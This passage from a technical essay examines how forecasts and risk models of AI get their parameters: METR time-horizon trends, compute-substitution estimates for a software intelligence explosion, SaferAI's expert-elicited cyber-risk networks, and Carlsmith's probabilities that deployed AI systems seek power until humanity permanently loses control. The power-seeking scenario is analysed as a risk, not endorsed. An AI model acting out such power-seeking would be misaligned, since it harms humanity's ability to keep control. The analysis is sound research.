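The periods overlap, so starting later leaves out the slower early years. The longest series also relies on older measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The interval for the 2023 figure runs from 107 to 161 days, and METR gives none for the 2024 figure. If computing power had grown at a steady rate throughout, an analyst who started in 2024 would estimate its effect on the horizon to be 2.2 times as strong as an analyst who started in 2019 would.

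More data have not shown which start date is right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and said the trend might have accelerated in 2024. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with observations up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023. Both are close to the January figures, and the gap between the two estimates remains.

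An analyst can have a reason for choosing a particular period of data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, prefers the data since 2023 because they better cover the period in which people have applied frontier AI to research. The argument is sensible, but it is a judgement about causes, which an analyst can't derive from the data series alone.

### When the relation itself shifts

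Starting the historical data late is the right choice if the causal relation has changed. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the findings. On an index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that figure very uncertain.

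If so, a weight from computing power to capability fitted to data up to October 2025 is now too low. Refitting it every year barely helps at first. If computing power grew equally in all seven transitions and only the last came after the change, the refitted slope would be 1.13 times the old one, while the current slope is 1.9 times the old one. The shift may also mean that the map lacks an arrow from capability back to research. With that arrow included, the other weights might have stayed constant, but there is only about a year of data for estimating the arrow's own weight.

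There are reasons to doubt the size of the shift. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The size of the shift also depends on which models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. That reading is hard to sustain when unreleased models are included, but analysts outside the company don't normally have data on them.

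### Concepts that nobody has measured

No one has a yearly record of how strong the safety culture is at AI companies. An analyst might use a proxy, such as the number of safety staff a company has, safety tests it publishes, or incidents it reports.

If a proxy equals the true concept plus unrelated noise, and the concept is the only cause in the regression, the fitted weight is

w · Var(x)/(Var(x) + Var(noise))

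where w is the true weight and x the true concept. If half of the proxy's variation is noise, a true weight of 0.6 comes out as 0.3. Other proxies can reverse the sign. Companies with a strong safety culture may report more of their incidents, so a regression of reported incidents on safety staff could suggest that safety staff cause them.

Tadepalli needs to know what share of AI research tasks AI can perform, but no public record contains this figure. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far each is automated, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the share from METR's time horizon. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that the hours of human work in longer tasks follow a power law. The share of work left to people is then proportional to h⁻ᵏ, where h is the horizon.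 With his central value of k, 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. Across his range for k, from 0.52 to 1.87, the figure runs from 30% to 73%. He estimates the central value from the lengths of 96 METR tasks, so its accuracy depends on how well those tasks represent research work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues that METR's time horizon overstates what AI can do in real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published comparable data, but it is still a direct reason not to treat growth in the horizon as growth in the ability to do real work.

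Without enough history, modellers sometimes borrow a number from another field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) set the influence of cognitive labour on technological progress at 0.7, because labour makes up around 70% of research spending in data from the US National Science Foundation. That figure describes human researchers across all fields. The paper acknowledges that AI labour is different, but argues that this is not clearly a reason to lower the number, since AI could also do some work that now counts as a non-labour cost.

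### Computing power and researchers

Even with measurements, the answer can depend on which equation the analyst chooses. The best example for AI is a possible software-driven acceleration, in which AI systems improve their successors' algorithms while the supply of chips stays fixed. AI could provide a vast amount of research labour, but research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour can't replace experiments, progress will stall.

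The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a lab that minimises its costs raises its computing power per researcher by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. No single edge weight in an FCM can represent σ, because it describes how two influences combine.

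For a long time modellers had to assume a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) set it to 1 and then tested how well the data supported that. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter". Epoch pointed to evidence from other parts of the economy as a guide, including a 2014 study of manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval.

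Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made an estimate from AI labs themselves. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

Here K is research computing power, H is the number of staff, w is their wage and r is the price of computing power. The constant could differ between labs. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and labs used much more of it per person. As a result, σ was estimated at 2.58, which makes the inputs strong substitutes.

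They then tried a different assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow along with AI models, in which case the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the latest model, not raw computing power. With a term for training computing power added to the equation, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

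The table shows how much effective research effort increases when labour grows a thousandfold and computing power stays fixed, assuming for illustration that the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Main estimate with raw computing power | 330 times |
| 1.49 | The same, with data since 2020 only | 160 times |
| 1 | Assumed in the 2022 paper | 32 times |
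| 0.89 | Main estimate with computing prices calculated differently | 16 times |
| 0 | Close to the estimate with frontier experiments | No increase |

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but this is true only for frontier experiments, where σ stayed near or below zero. For raw computing power, using different prices lowered σ from well above 1 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, so the estimate with those prices is too imprecise to tell whether σ is above or below 1.

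Whitfill and Wu also had no historical data on research computing power, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. In the version with frontier experiments, the number of possible experiments is research computing power divided by training computing power, so this assumption makes the number the same for every lab in every year. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why this version accounts for 98% of the variation.

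On the other hand, if raw computing power were the right input, adding the term for training should not have changed the estimate of σ much, yet the estimate changed completely. That counts against the estimate of 2.58, but it doesn't establish that σ is near zero, because both equations could be wrong. For instance, a lab that can't hire fast enough will use more computing power per person whether or not computing power is a good substitute for people.

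To see what σ implies for an acceleration, let A be the quality of algorithms and F the effective research effort. Whitfill and Wu assume that A improves at the rate

θ A^φ F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ describes how past improvements affect the search for new ones, and λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work. Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. With γ as the weight on computing power, growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

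- σ above 1: φ + λ > 1
- σ equal to 1: φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1
- σ below 1: φ > 1

For example, if φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, only the condition for σ above 1 holds. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If they increase the effective computing power for research as much as they increase it for running AI researchers, both inputs grow together, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 for any σ. This works for raw computing power. With frontier experiments, unless a lab stops making its models larger, the gain cancels out because the same algorithms also increase the effective size of the frontier model.

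Others have kept σ at 1 and argued about the weights. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts two thirds of the weight on computing power. This cuts the contribution of AI labour to a third and leaves the returns to research too low for an explosion. The value of λ is also uncertain. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one.

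Later work has not resolved the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams get or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The cheaper method would again estimate the parameter from expert judgement instead of fitting it to data.

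Tadepalli's σ is a related but different quantity, the substitutability between research tasks. He uses a baseline of 0.61, borrowed from an Epoch model, with a range from 0 to 0.83. His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, but he says this figure is not a probability. Learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, but the model assumes that σ is below 1.

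### Three kinds of edge

How far past data can help with an arrow depends first on whether anyone has measured the concepts at its ends.

| Measured | Example | What a fit can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends | Training computing power → benchmark scores | A weight, if the cause has varied separately from other causes |
| One end | Strictness of AI rules → deployment | A weight for a proxy, such as the number of laws |
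| Neither end | Commercial pressure → safety culture | Nothing without proxies for both |

It can be hard to tell from a complete spreadsheet which kind an arrow belongs to. Whitfill and Wu had a value of research computing power for every lab and year, but all of them came from one ratio. An arrow can move up the table when someone publishes new data. For example, if Anthropic released its ratings of the 378 kinds of research task, modellers could replace Tadepalli's proxy with a direct measure, at least for that company.

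When the other weights have been estimated, a modeller can sometimes calculate how large the missing one must be for a conclusion to hold. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an effect for a 1% change in its cause. They put the return to research effort at about 1 and the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, but the response of research effort to capability is missing. Progress would accelerate by itself if the product exceeded 1, so the missing elasticity would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest roughly 0.09, and the figure appears to be rising. These reports are too unreliable for the gap between 0.09 and 0.15 to rule out an acceleration, but the calculation shows how precise the estimate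 of the missing weight needs to be.

Experts can supply a weight for an arrow such as the one from commercial pressure to safety culture, but nobody can check it against historical data. Interviews, leaked documents and inquiries into past accidents may show that the influence exists and which way it runs, but they rarely show whether its weight should be 0.3 or 0.6.

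## How do current AI risk and forecasting models set their parameters?

SaferAI has published the most detailed account of how a model of AI risk gets its numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of the nine models is a Bayesian network that estimates the expected damage per year:

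damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modellers first choose scenarios, break each one into these four factors, and estimate the factors for a world without useful AI. They then pick benchmarks of AI capability, ask experts how each factor would change at different scores, and combine the answers by simulation.

SaferAI defines a scenario by its attacker, its target and its type of attack. Its categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, which it cut to nine. These range from an amateur who uses phishing to redirect a company's invoices to a state agency that steals missile and aircraft designs. The other seven cover data theft, the sale of stolen logins, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected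 AI to help attackers noticeably, so the share of scenarios that show an increase in risk is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

### Ten ransomware gangs

SaferAI's most fully documented scenario is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts its systems, and demands money to unlock the systems and keep the data private. Such gangs usually work as affiliates, renting their software from a larger criminal operator.

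For example, SaferAI's baseline for the number of attackers in this scenario is ten gangs, which it reached as follows.

| Group | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight main operators | 700 | Extrapolated from one operator, LockBit, which had 193 |
| Gangs of about ten people | 200 | Assumed to be roughly a third |
| Gangs that attack companies of this size | 80 | Assumed to be 40%, in line with statistics on victims |
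| Gangs that both steal and encrypt data | 32 | 40%, from one of several conflicting sources |
| Gangs that break in through a software flaw | About 10 | 29%, from a survey of companies |

This baseline comes from historical data, but the modellers used judgement to fill gaps at almost every step. Nobody had counted the gangs of ten, so they assumed a share. For the share of gangs that both steal and encrypt data, they chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure. Other sources they list found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, but these figures include thefts without encryption. Using 83% instead of 40% would have given 19 gangs.

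The range around the baseline is 1 to 40 gangs. SaferAI calculated the lower end by using low values for several of the shares at once, and the upper end by using high values for several. If errors in the shares are independent, they are unlikely to all fall on the same side, so the range is probably wider than the 90% interval it is meant to be.

The other factors mix data and judgement in the same way. SaferAI put the number of attempts at 200 per gang per year after finding three conflicting figures: 150 based on the gang's working time, 350 based on records of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income needed to keep the gang together. The figure of 350 assumes that 10% of attempts succeed, but the model's own estimate is 6.4%. At that rate, the same records would imply about 550 attempts, which is above the top of SaferAI's range.

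The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, such as getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and spreading through the network (65%). A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, most of it for recovery. Multiplying the four factors gives about $102 million a year.

SaferAI could check part of this baseline against an outside figure. The ten gangs would collect about $20 million in ransoms, which scales up to $600 million for all affiliates. The analytics company Chainalysis put worldwide ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The totals are close, but this is weak evidence about any single factor, because twice as many gangs making half as many attempts would produce the same total.

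### From benchmark scores to attackers

There are no historical data on how many gangs there would be if criminals had more capable AI, so SaferAI asked experts to base their estimates on benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. SaferAI used BountyBench for the number of attackers because its tasks resemble the early stages of an attack.

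The modellers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose a few from across the range. For each task, they asked experts to estimate the factor's value if that task were the hardest an AI system could solve and attackers had full access to the system. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed and revised their answers under the IDEA protocol.

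The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, for ten factors at five levels of capability. To limit the work, SaferAI did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it invited took part.

The experts disagreed about whether AI would create more gangs. Some argued that the main barriers to entry aren't technical, since LockBit required a deposit of one bitcoin and gangs need a reputation before victims take their threats seriously. Others expected newcomers to work without an operator by using old, publicly available ransomware, or expected existing gangs to switch to this kind of attack. The experts' estimates therefore depend on their beliefs about the criminal market, which BountyBench doesn't measure.

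To apply the experts' answers to the AI of 2025, SaferAI had to place that AI on the scale of difficulty. The best system with published BountyBench results had solved five of the 47 tasks in SaferAI's list, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, so the experts were estimating the effect of a system with a sharp cutoff in ability that the real system lacked. SaferAI also thought it was probably underestimating the best AI of the time, because newer systems did not yet have published results.

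The table shows the resulting estimates for the number of gangs. The estimates in the two rows with AI come from language models simulating experts, which SaferAI used to produce estimates for all nine scenarios.

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without useful AI | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| With the AI of 2025 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 57.8 |
| With AI that can solve all the tasks | 5.1 | 17.7 | 63.9 |

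The most likely number of gangs rises by 20% with the AI of 2025 and by 77% with AI that can solve everything in the benchmarks. Even the larger increase is smaller than the 90% increase, from 10 to 19 gangs, that comes from choosing another source for one baseline share. An error in the baseline matters less for the ratio between the rows if the experts think in proportions. But if they add the number of newcomers they expect to a baseline of 10, a wrong baseline also distorts the ratio.

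### From ranges to annual damage

SaferAI fits a distribution to each answer. It uses a Beta distribution for probabilities and a stretched version, the PERT distribution, for quantities such as the number of gangs. A PERT distribution has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, and its mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b)/6

For the baseline number of gangs, the most likely value m is 10, the minimum a can't be below zero, and the maximum b has to be at least 40 to fit the expert range. The mean is therefore at least 13.3, a third higher than m.

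A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The results of 100,000 runs form a distribution for expected annual damage. Taking every factor from the same expert preserves the connections between that person's answers. For example, if an expert expects both many more gangs and much more successful ones, some runs will combine both increases.

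For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' answers give a most likely damage of $103 million a year with the AI of 2025, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves all the tasks, the most likely damage is $196 million a year, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

Comparing the $103 million with the baseline of $102 million does not show whether AI made a difference, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. The two methods can give very different results. For an attack with the AI of 2025, multiplying the most likely values for each step gives an 11% chance of success, or 3.7% if the victim's payment counts as a further step, while the most likely chance of success in the simulation is 1.6%. SaferAI therefore measures uplift as the ratio between the means of two simulated distributions.

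The ranges still leave out several sources of uncertainty. They describe uncertainty about average annual damage, and Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risk where rare, extreme attacks cause much of the harm. The network also can't contain feedback loops, so it omits two effects. A higher chance of success doesn't attract more attackers, although the researchers acknowledge that it probably would, and this omission makes the estimate too low. Defenders don't respond to the additional attacks either, which makes the estimate too high.

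### Human experts and simulated ones

The nine human experts rated only the scenario of a ransomware attack on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five roles such as malware analyst and threat-intelligence analyst. The two panels can therefore be compared only on the ransomware scenario.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if one panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half as large as another's, its estimate of total damage is an eighth as large. In SaferAI's comparison, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. The humans had rated fewer benchmark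 tasks, so SaferAI had to use slightly different tasks for the two panels when it modelled the AI of 2025, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the humans did, as other comparisons of models and people have found. The humans became more uncertain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems used in attacks. The simulated experts showed no clear trend in their uncertainty. They sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, although their instructions specified that it could also solve all the easier ones.

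None of this shows which panel was more accurate. The human estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. It measures whether experts recognise that they are outliers, not whether they are accurate, since an outlier may be right.

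SaferAI's other checks have the same limitation. To test a reviewer, it sent him twelve baseline probabilities, three of which it had falsified, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he read the numbers critically, but the test can't reveal errors that he and the modellers share. In another test, the simulated experts' estimates of uplift differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when they started from a system's score on BountyBench instead of Cybench.

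A better test would compare predictions with measured effects. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before researchers run trials of AI assistance in cyberattacks, and to compare its models with security companies' records. One of its predictions is that the number of ransomware attacks per gang will rise once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and it expects the rise to be large enough for those companies to notice. But in the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely number of attempts rises only from 200 to 250 a year. That increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in criminal activity, or to attribute to one level of AI capability while AI keeps improving.

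### When AI seems to reduce risk

With the AI of 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. This is partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It is also partly because they tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baselines, which often have a long upper tail.

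A model can show an effect of AI that an expert did not predict if the expert's range differs from the baseline range. Suppose the baseline number of attackers has a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 60, which gives a PERT mean of 16.7. If an expert thinks AI would change nothing but gives a range of 5 to 15 around the same best guess, the mean falls to 10, and the model shows a 40% drop in the number of attackers. A modeller can avoid this by asking experts for the ratio between the values with and without AI, and applying it to the baseline distribution.

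The results for eight of the nine scenarios therefore depend on a method whose estimates were much lower than the humans' in the one case SaferAI could compare. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Its baselines and lists of reasons for and against uplift are probably more useful at this stage, because other experts can see which assumptions they disagree with.

### Setting a threshold for cyber risk

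One use for such models is to decide when an AI system is too dangerous to release. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds for cyber risk that AI companies had published by late 2025. Most described a capability in words. Microsoft's referred to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of a given skill, and Anthropic's to the ability to "significantly enhance" destructive attacks. Evaluators who agree about everything a system can do could still disagree about whether it has crossed such a threshold.

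Some companies set more specific thresholds. The start-up Magic included a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta started from outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and worked back to the abilities an AI system would need. Even so, Jackson and colleagues conclude that many of the thresholds rest on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence.

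They propose Bayesian networks as a remedy because these can combine results from benchmarks and red-team exercises (in which testers try to make a system do harm) with information about real attacks, and modellers can update them when new evidence arrives. They illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing, breaking qualitative findings about the threat into measurable variables. They don't propose a specific threshold.

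A numerical threshold avoids the ambiguity of a word such as "significantly", but whether an AI passes can depend on which experts supply the estimates. Suppose a regulator would accept at most a 5% chance that expected annual damage from SaferAI's ransomware scenario exceeds $2 billion. The simulated experts' estimates put the 95th percentile of damage at $1.7 billion for the AI of 2025, which would pass, and at $2.9 billion for AI that solves all the benchmark tasks, which would fail. But the human experts expected a far larger increase, so the AI of 2025 might well fail on their estimates.

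### Carlsmith's argument and the disagreement between experts

For the risk that AI systems themselves take power, there are no past cases from which to calculate a baseline. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, which AMTAIR later turned into a network, comes entirely from his own judgement. He gave probabilities for six claims about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

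- It becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- Building them so that they don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage: 65%.
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
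- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product of the six numbers is about 5%, and small changes in them have a large combined effect. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%.

The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), on which AMTAIR builds, began by mapping the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate about advanced AI. Some of its members later built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model, in which readers can replace his probabilities with their own and find which claims they disagree on. Users must also decide how to combine several people's answers, because the result depends on the order of the calculation.

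Suppose one expert gives each of six claims a probability of 90% and another gives each 40%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives overall probabilities of 53% and 0.4%, which average 27%. But if the modeller averages the answers to each claim first, every claim gets 65% and the overall probability is 7.5%. The lower figure comes from mixing the two experts' views within a single chain of claims, which produces a set of probabilities that neither expert holds. SaferAI avoids this problem by drawing all the factors in a run from one expert. The 27% average still doesn't show how much the experts disagree, so a modeller should also report each expert's overall probability.

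### Causal graphs without weights

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method in 2021 that needs no numerical parameters. In their collaborative causal graphs, experts identify milestones in AI progress and draw arrows between them to show dependencies. A milestone on which many others depend is a "canary", an early warning that deserves monitoring. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with progress towards high-level machine intelligence and with harmful effects of language models.

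A causal graph without weights can help identify which influences to investigate, but not which are stronger. Comparing policies would require adding weights, and the experts who drew the arrows would be the obvious people to ask for them.

None of the models in this section is an FCM. The closest published example is probably Panda and colleagues' map of generative AI, whose weights come from the verbs in a newspaper article. There seems to be no published FCM of AI risk whose weights come from a panel of experts or a fit to historical data.

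### Forecasting when AI will automate research

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will automate programming and then AI research. Unlike Carlsmith's model, its models extrapolate a trend, the growth in METR's time horizon. The project's researchers estimate the recent growth rate from past data, but they have to judge how long the horizon must become before AI can replace human programmers, and whether growth will speed up before then.

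The judgement about growth can matter more than the data. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 39 months instead of 60, and twenty take 53 months instead of 120. An infinite number would take

6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after five years. The current horizon doesn't appear in this formula. A forecaster who started from one minute would get the same date as one who started from ten hours. If each doubling took only 5% less time than the one before, the date would be ten years away.

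The blogger titotal made this one of his main criticisms of the version published with *AI 2027* in 2025. He argued that the accelerating curve had little support in the data and largely determined the result. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the corrections but defended the idea of acceleration. He argued that if an AI system can eventually do any task that people can, of any length, its horizon is infinite, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

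A later version, from December 2025, represents the feedback more explicitly. In this version, automated programming and better research judgement speed up AI progress, which improves both. This makes the assumptions easier to examine but adds parameters for which there is little historical data, such as the speedup from choosing better experiments.

### Where the parameters come from

| Model | From data | From judgement | Treatment of uncertainty |
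|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | Past attacks, ransoms and recovery costs | Gaps in the baseline and every effect of AI | Ranges combined by simulation |
| Jackson and colleagues' proposal | AI evaluations and evidence on attacks | Qualitative findings about the threat | Probabilities in a Bayesian network |
| Carlsmith's argument, as used by MTAIR | None directly | All six probabilities | Comparison of different people's answers |
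| Cremer and Whittlestone's graphs | None | Milestones and arrows, without weights | Not numerical |
| AI Futures Project's model | Past growth in the time horizon | Future acceleration and the horizon needed for automation | Ranges combined by simulation |

Modellers who have historical data mostly use them to describe the starting point or the recent trend, and use judgement to estimate the change that AI will make. SaferAI and the AI Futures Project both do this, though SaferAI's baseline also contains a good deal of judgement. Carlsmith can't do this because his argument has no measured baseline.

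The arrows that lead from AI capability to harm are the ones policymakers care about most, but they have the least data behind them, because criminals' use of past AI is poorly recorded and nobody can observe the effects of future AI. For example, a better count of ransomware gangs would improve SaferAI's estimate of current damage, but it wouldn't show whether more capable AI would produce 12 gangs, 18 or 100.

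## How can expert judgement and data be combined?

Many published Bayesian networks combine the two sources. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 44 networks of ecosystem services, of which 23 combined expert judgement with data, 13 used expert judgement without learning from data, and 8 used data alone. There are at least five ways to combine them, which differ in what each source supplies.

| Method | From experts | From data | Where it breaks |
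|---|---|---|---|
| One source for each arrow | Some of the weights | The other weights | The two sets of weights are on different scales |
| Expert values as priors | A value and a range for each weight | An estimate and a standard error | The experts are overconfident or the data are biased |
| Constrained fit | Signs, orderings or ranges | The weights that fit best within them | A constraint is false |
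| Fixed weights, tuned curve | All the weights | The shape of f for each concept | The ratios between the weights are wrong |
| Averaged outputs | One complete map | Another complete map | The maps predict different kinds of behaviour |

### One source for each arrow

The simplest approach is to estimate edge weights from data where both variables have been measured and ask experts for the rest. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) relies mainly on expert opinion and uses data where possible. *Learning from both experts and data* (2019) describes earlier work that consulted experts only about variables without data, typically events too rare to appear in the records. SaferAI similarly takes its baseline mostly from historical data and asks experts to estimate AI's effect.

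The result is an ordinary map, but its two sets of weights may be on different scales. An expert's "strong" might become 0.75 while an equally strong influence gets a fitted weight of 0.3. The experts' arrows would then have more effect than they should. A modeller can check for this by asking the experts to also rate a few of the fitted arrows. If they rate S→C at 0.7 and its fitted weight is 0.35, halving all their ratings puts them on the data's scale, provided they use the rating scale the same way for every arrow.

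Arrows into the same concept also can't be treated separately. If experts supply the weight for R→D and the modeller regresses deployment on capability alone, the weight on capability will absorb part of the effect of restrictions. The modeller should first subtract the experts' −0.5 × R(t) from the log-odds of deployment, then regress the remainder on capability. This requires a record of restrictions, which would also have let the data help estimate R→D, so choosing one source per arrow discards information.

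### Expert values as priors

A prior lets both sources contribute to the same weight. Suppose experts put the weight of D→I at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a regression gives 0.1 with a standard error of 0.4. Both figures must refer to the same quantity, here the change in the log-odds of incidents when deployment moves from 0 to 1 and the map's other concepts stay fixed. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the best combination weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty:

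expert precision = 1/0.2² = 25
data precision = 1/0.4² = 6.25
combined weight = (25 × 0.5 + 6.25 × 0.1)/31.25 = 0.42
combined standard deviation = 1/√31.25 = 0.18

If the standard error were 0.1, the data would have a precision of 100, and the result would be 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The experts' share in the average would fall from 80% to 20%.

Ridge regression gives the same answer if it pulls the weight towards the expert value instead of towards zero. The modeller chooses w to minimise

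Σ(y − wx)² + λ(w − 0.5)²

where x is deployment and y is the log-odds of incidents one step later, both measured from their averages. van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, give the solution for any number of causes. With one cause it is

w = (Σxy + 0.5λ)/(Σx² + λ)

Suppose Σx² is 0.25, Σxy is 0.025 and the errors in y have a standard deviation of 0.2. Least squares gives 0.025/0.25 = 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2/√0.25 = 0.4, as before. The variance of the errors divided by the variance of the experts' prior, λ, is 0.04/0.04 = 1, so w is 0.525/1.25 = 0.42. Ordinary ridge regression with the same λ would give 0.02, because it amounts to using a prior centred on zero.

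van Wieringen and Binder also describe the method as a correction to prior knowledge. The modeller subtracts the experts' prediction from the data and uses ordinary ridge regression on the remainder. In the example the data call for a correction of −0.4, which the penalty shrinks to −0.08.

With several causes, the prior matters most where the data are weakest. In the earlier example where computing power and research spending rose together, the fitted weights were 0.9 and −0.2, although the true ones were 0.4 and 0.3. If experts give both causes 0.5, each with an independent standard deviation of 0.2, the combined weights are 0.41 and 0.32. The data lower the total from 1.0 to 0.73, while the experts' equal estimates remove the implausible gap between the fitted weights. But the data provide little evidence about how to split the total between the causes, so if the experts had said 0.8 and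 0.2, the combined weights would have been 0.69 and 0.04.

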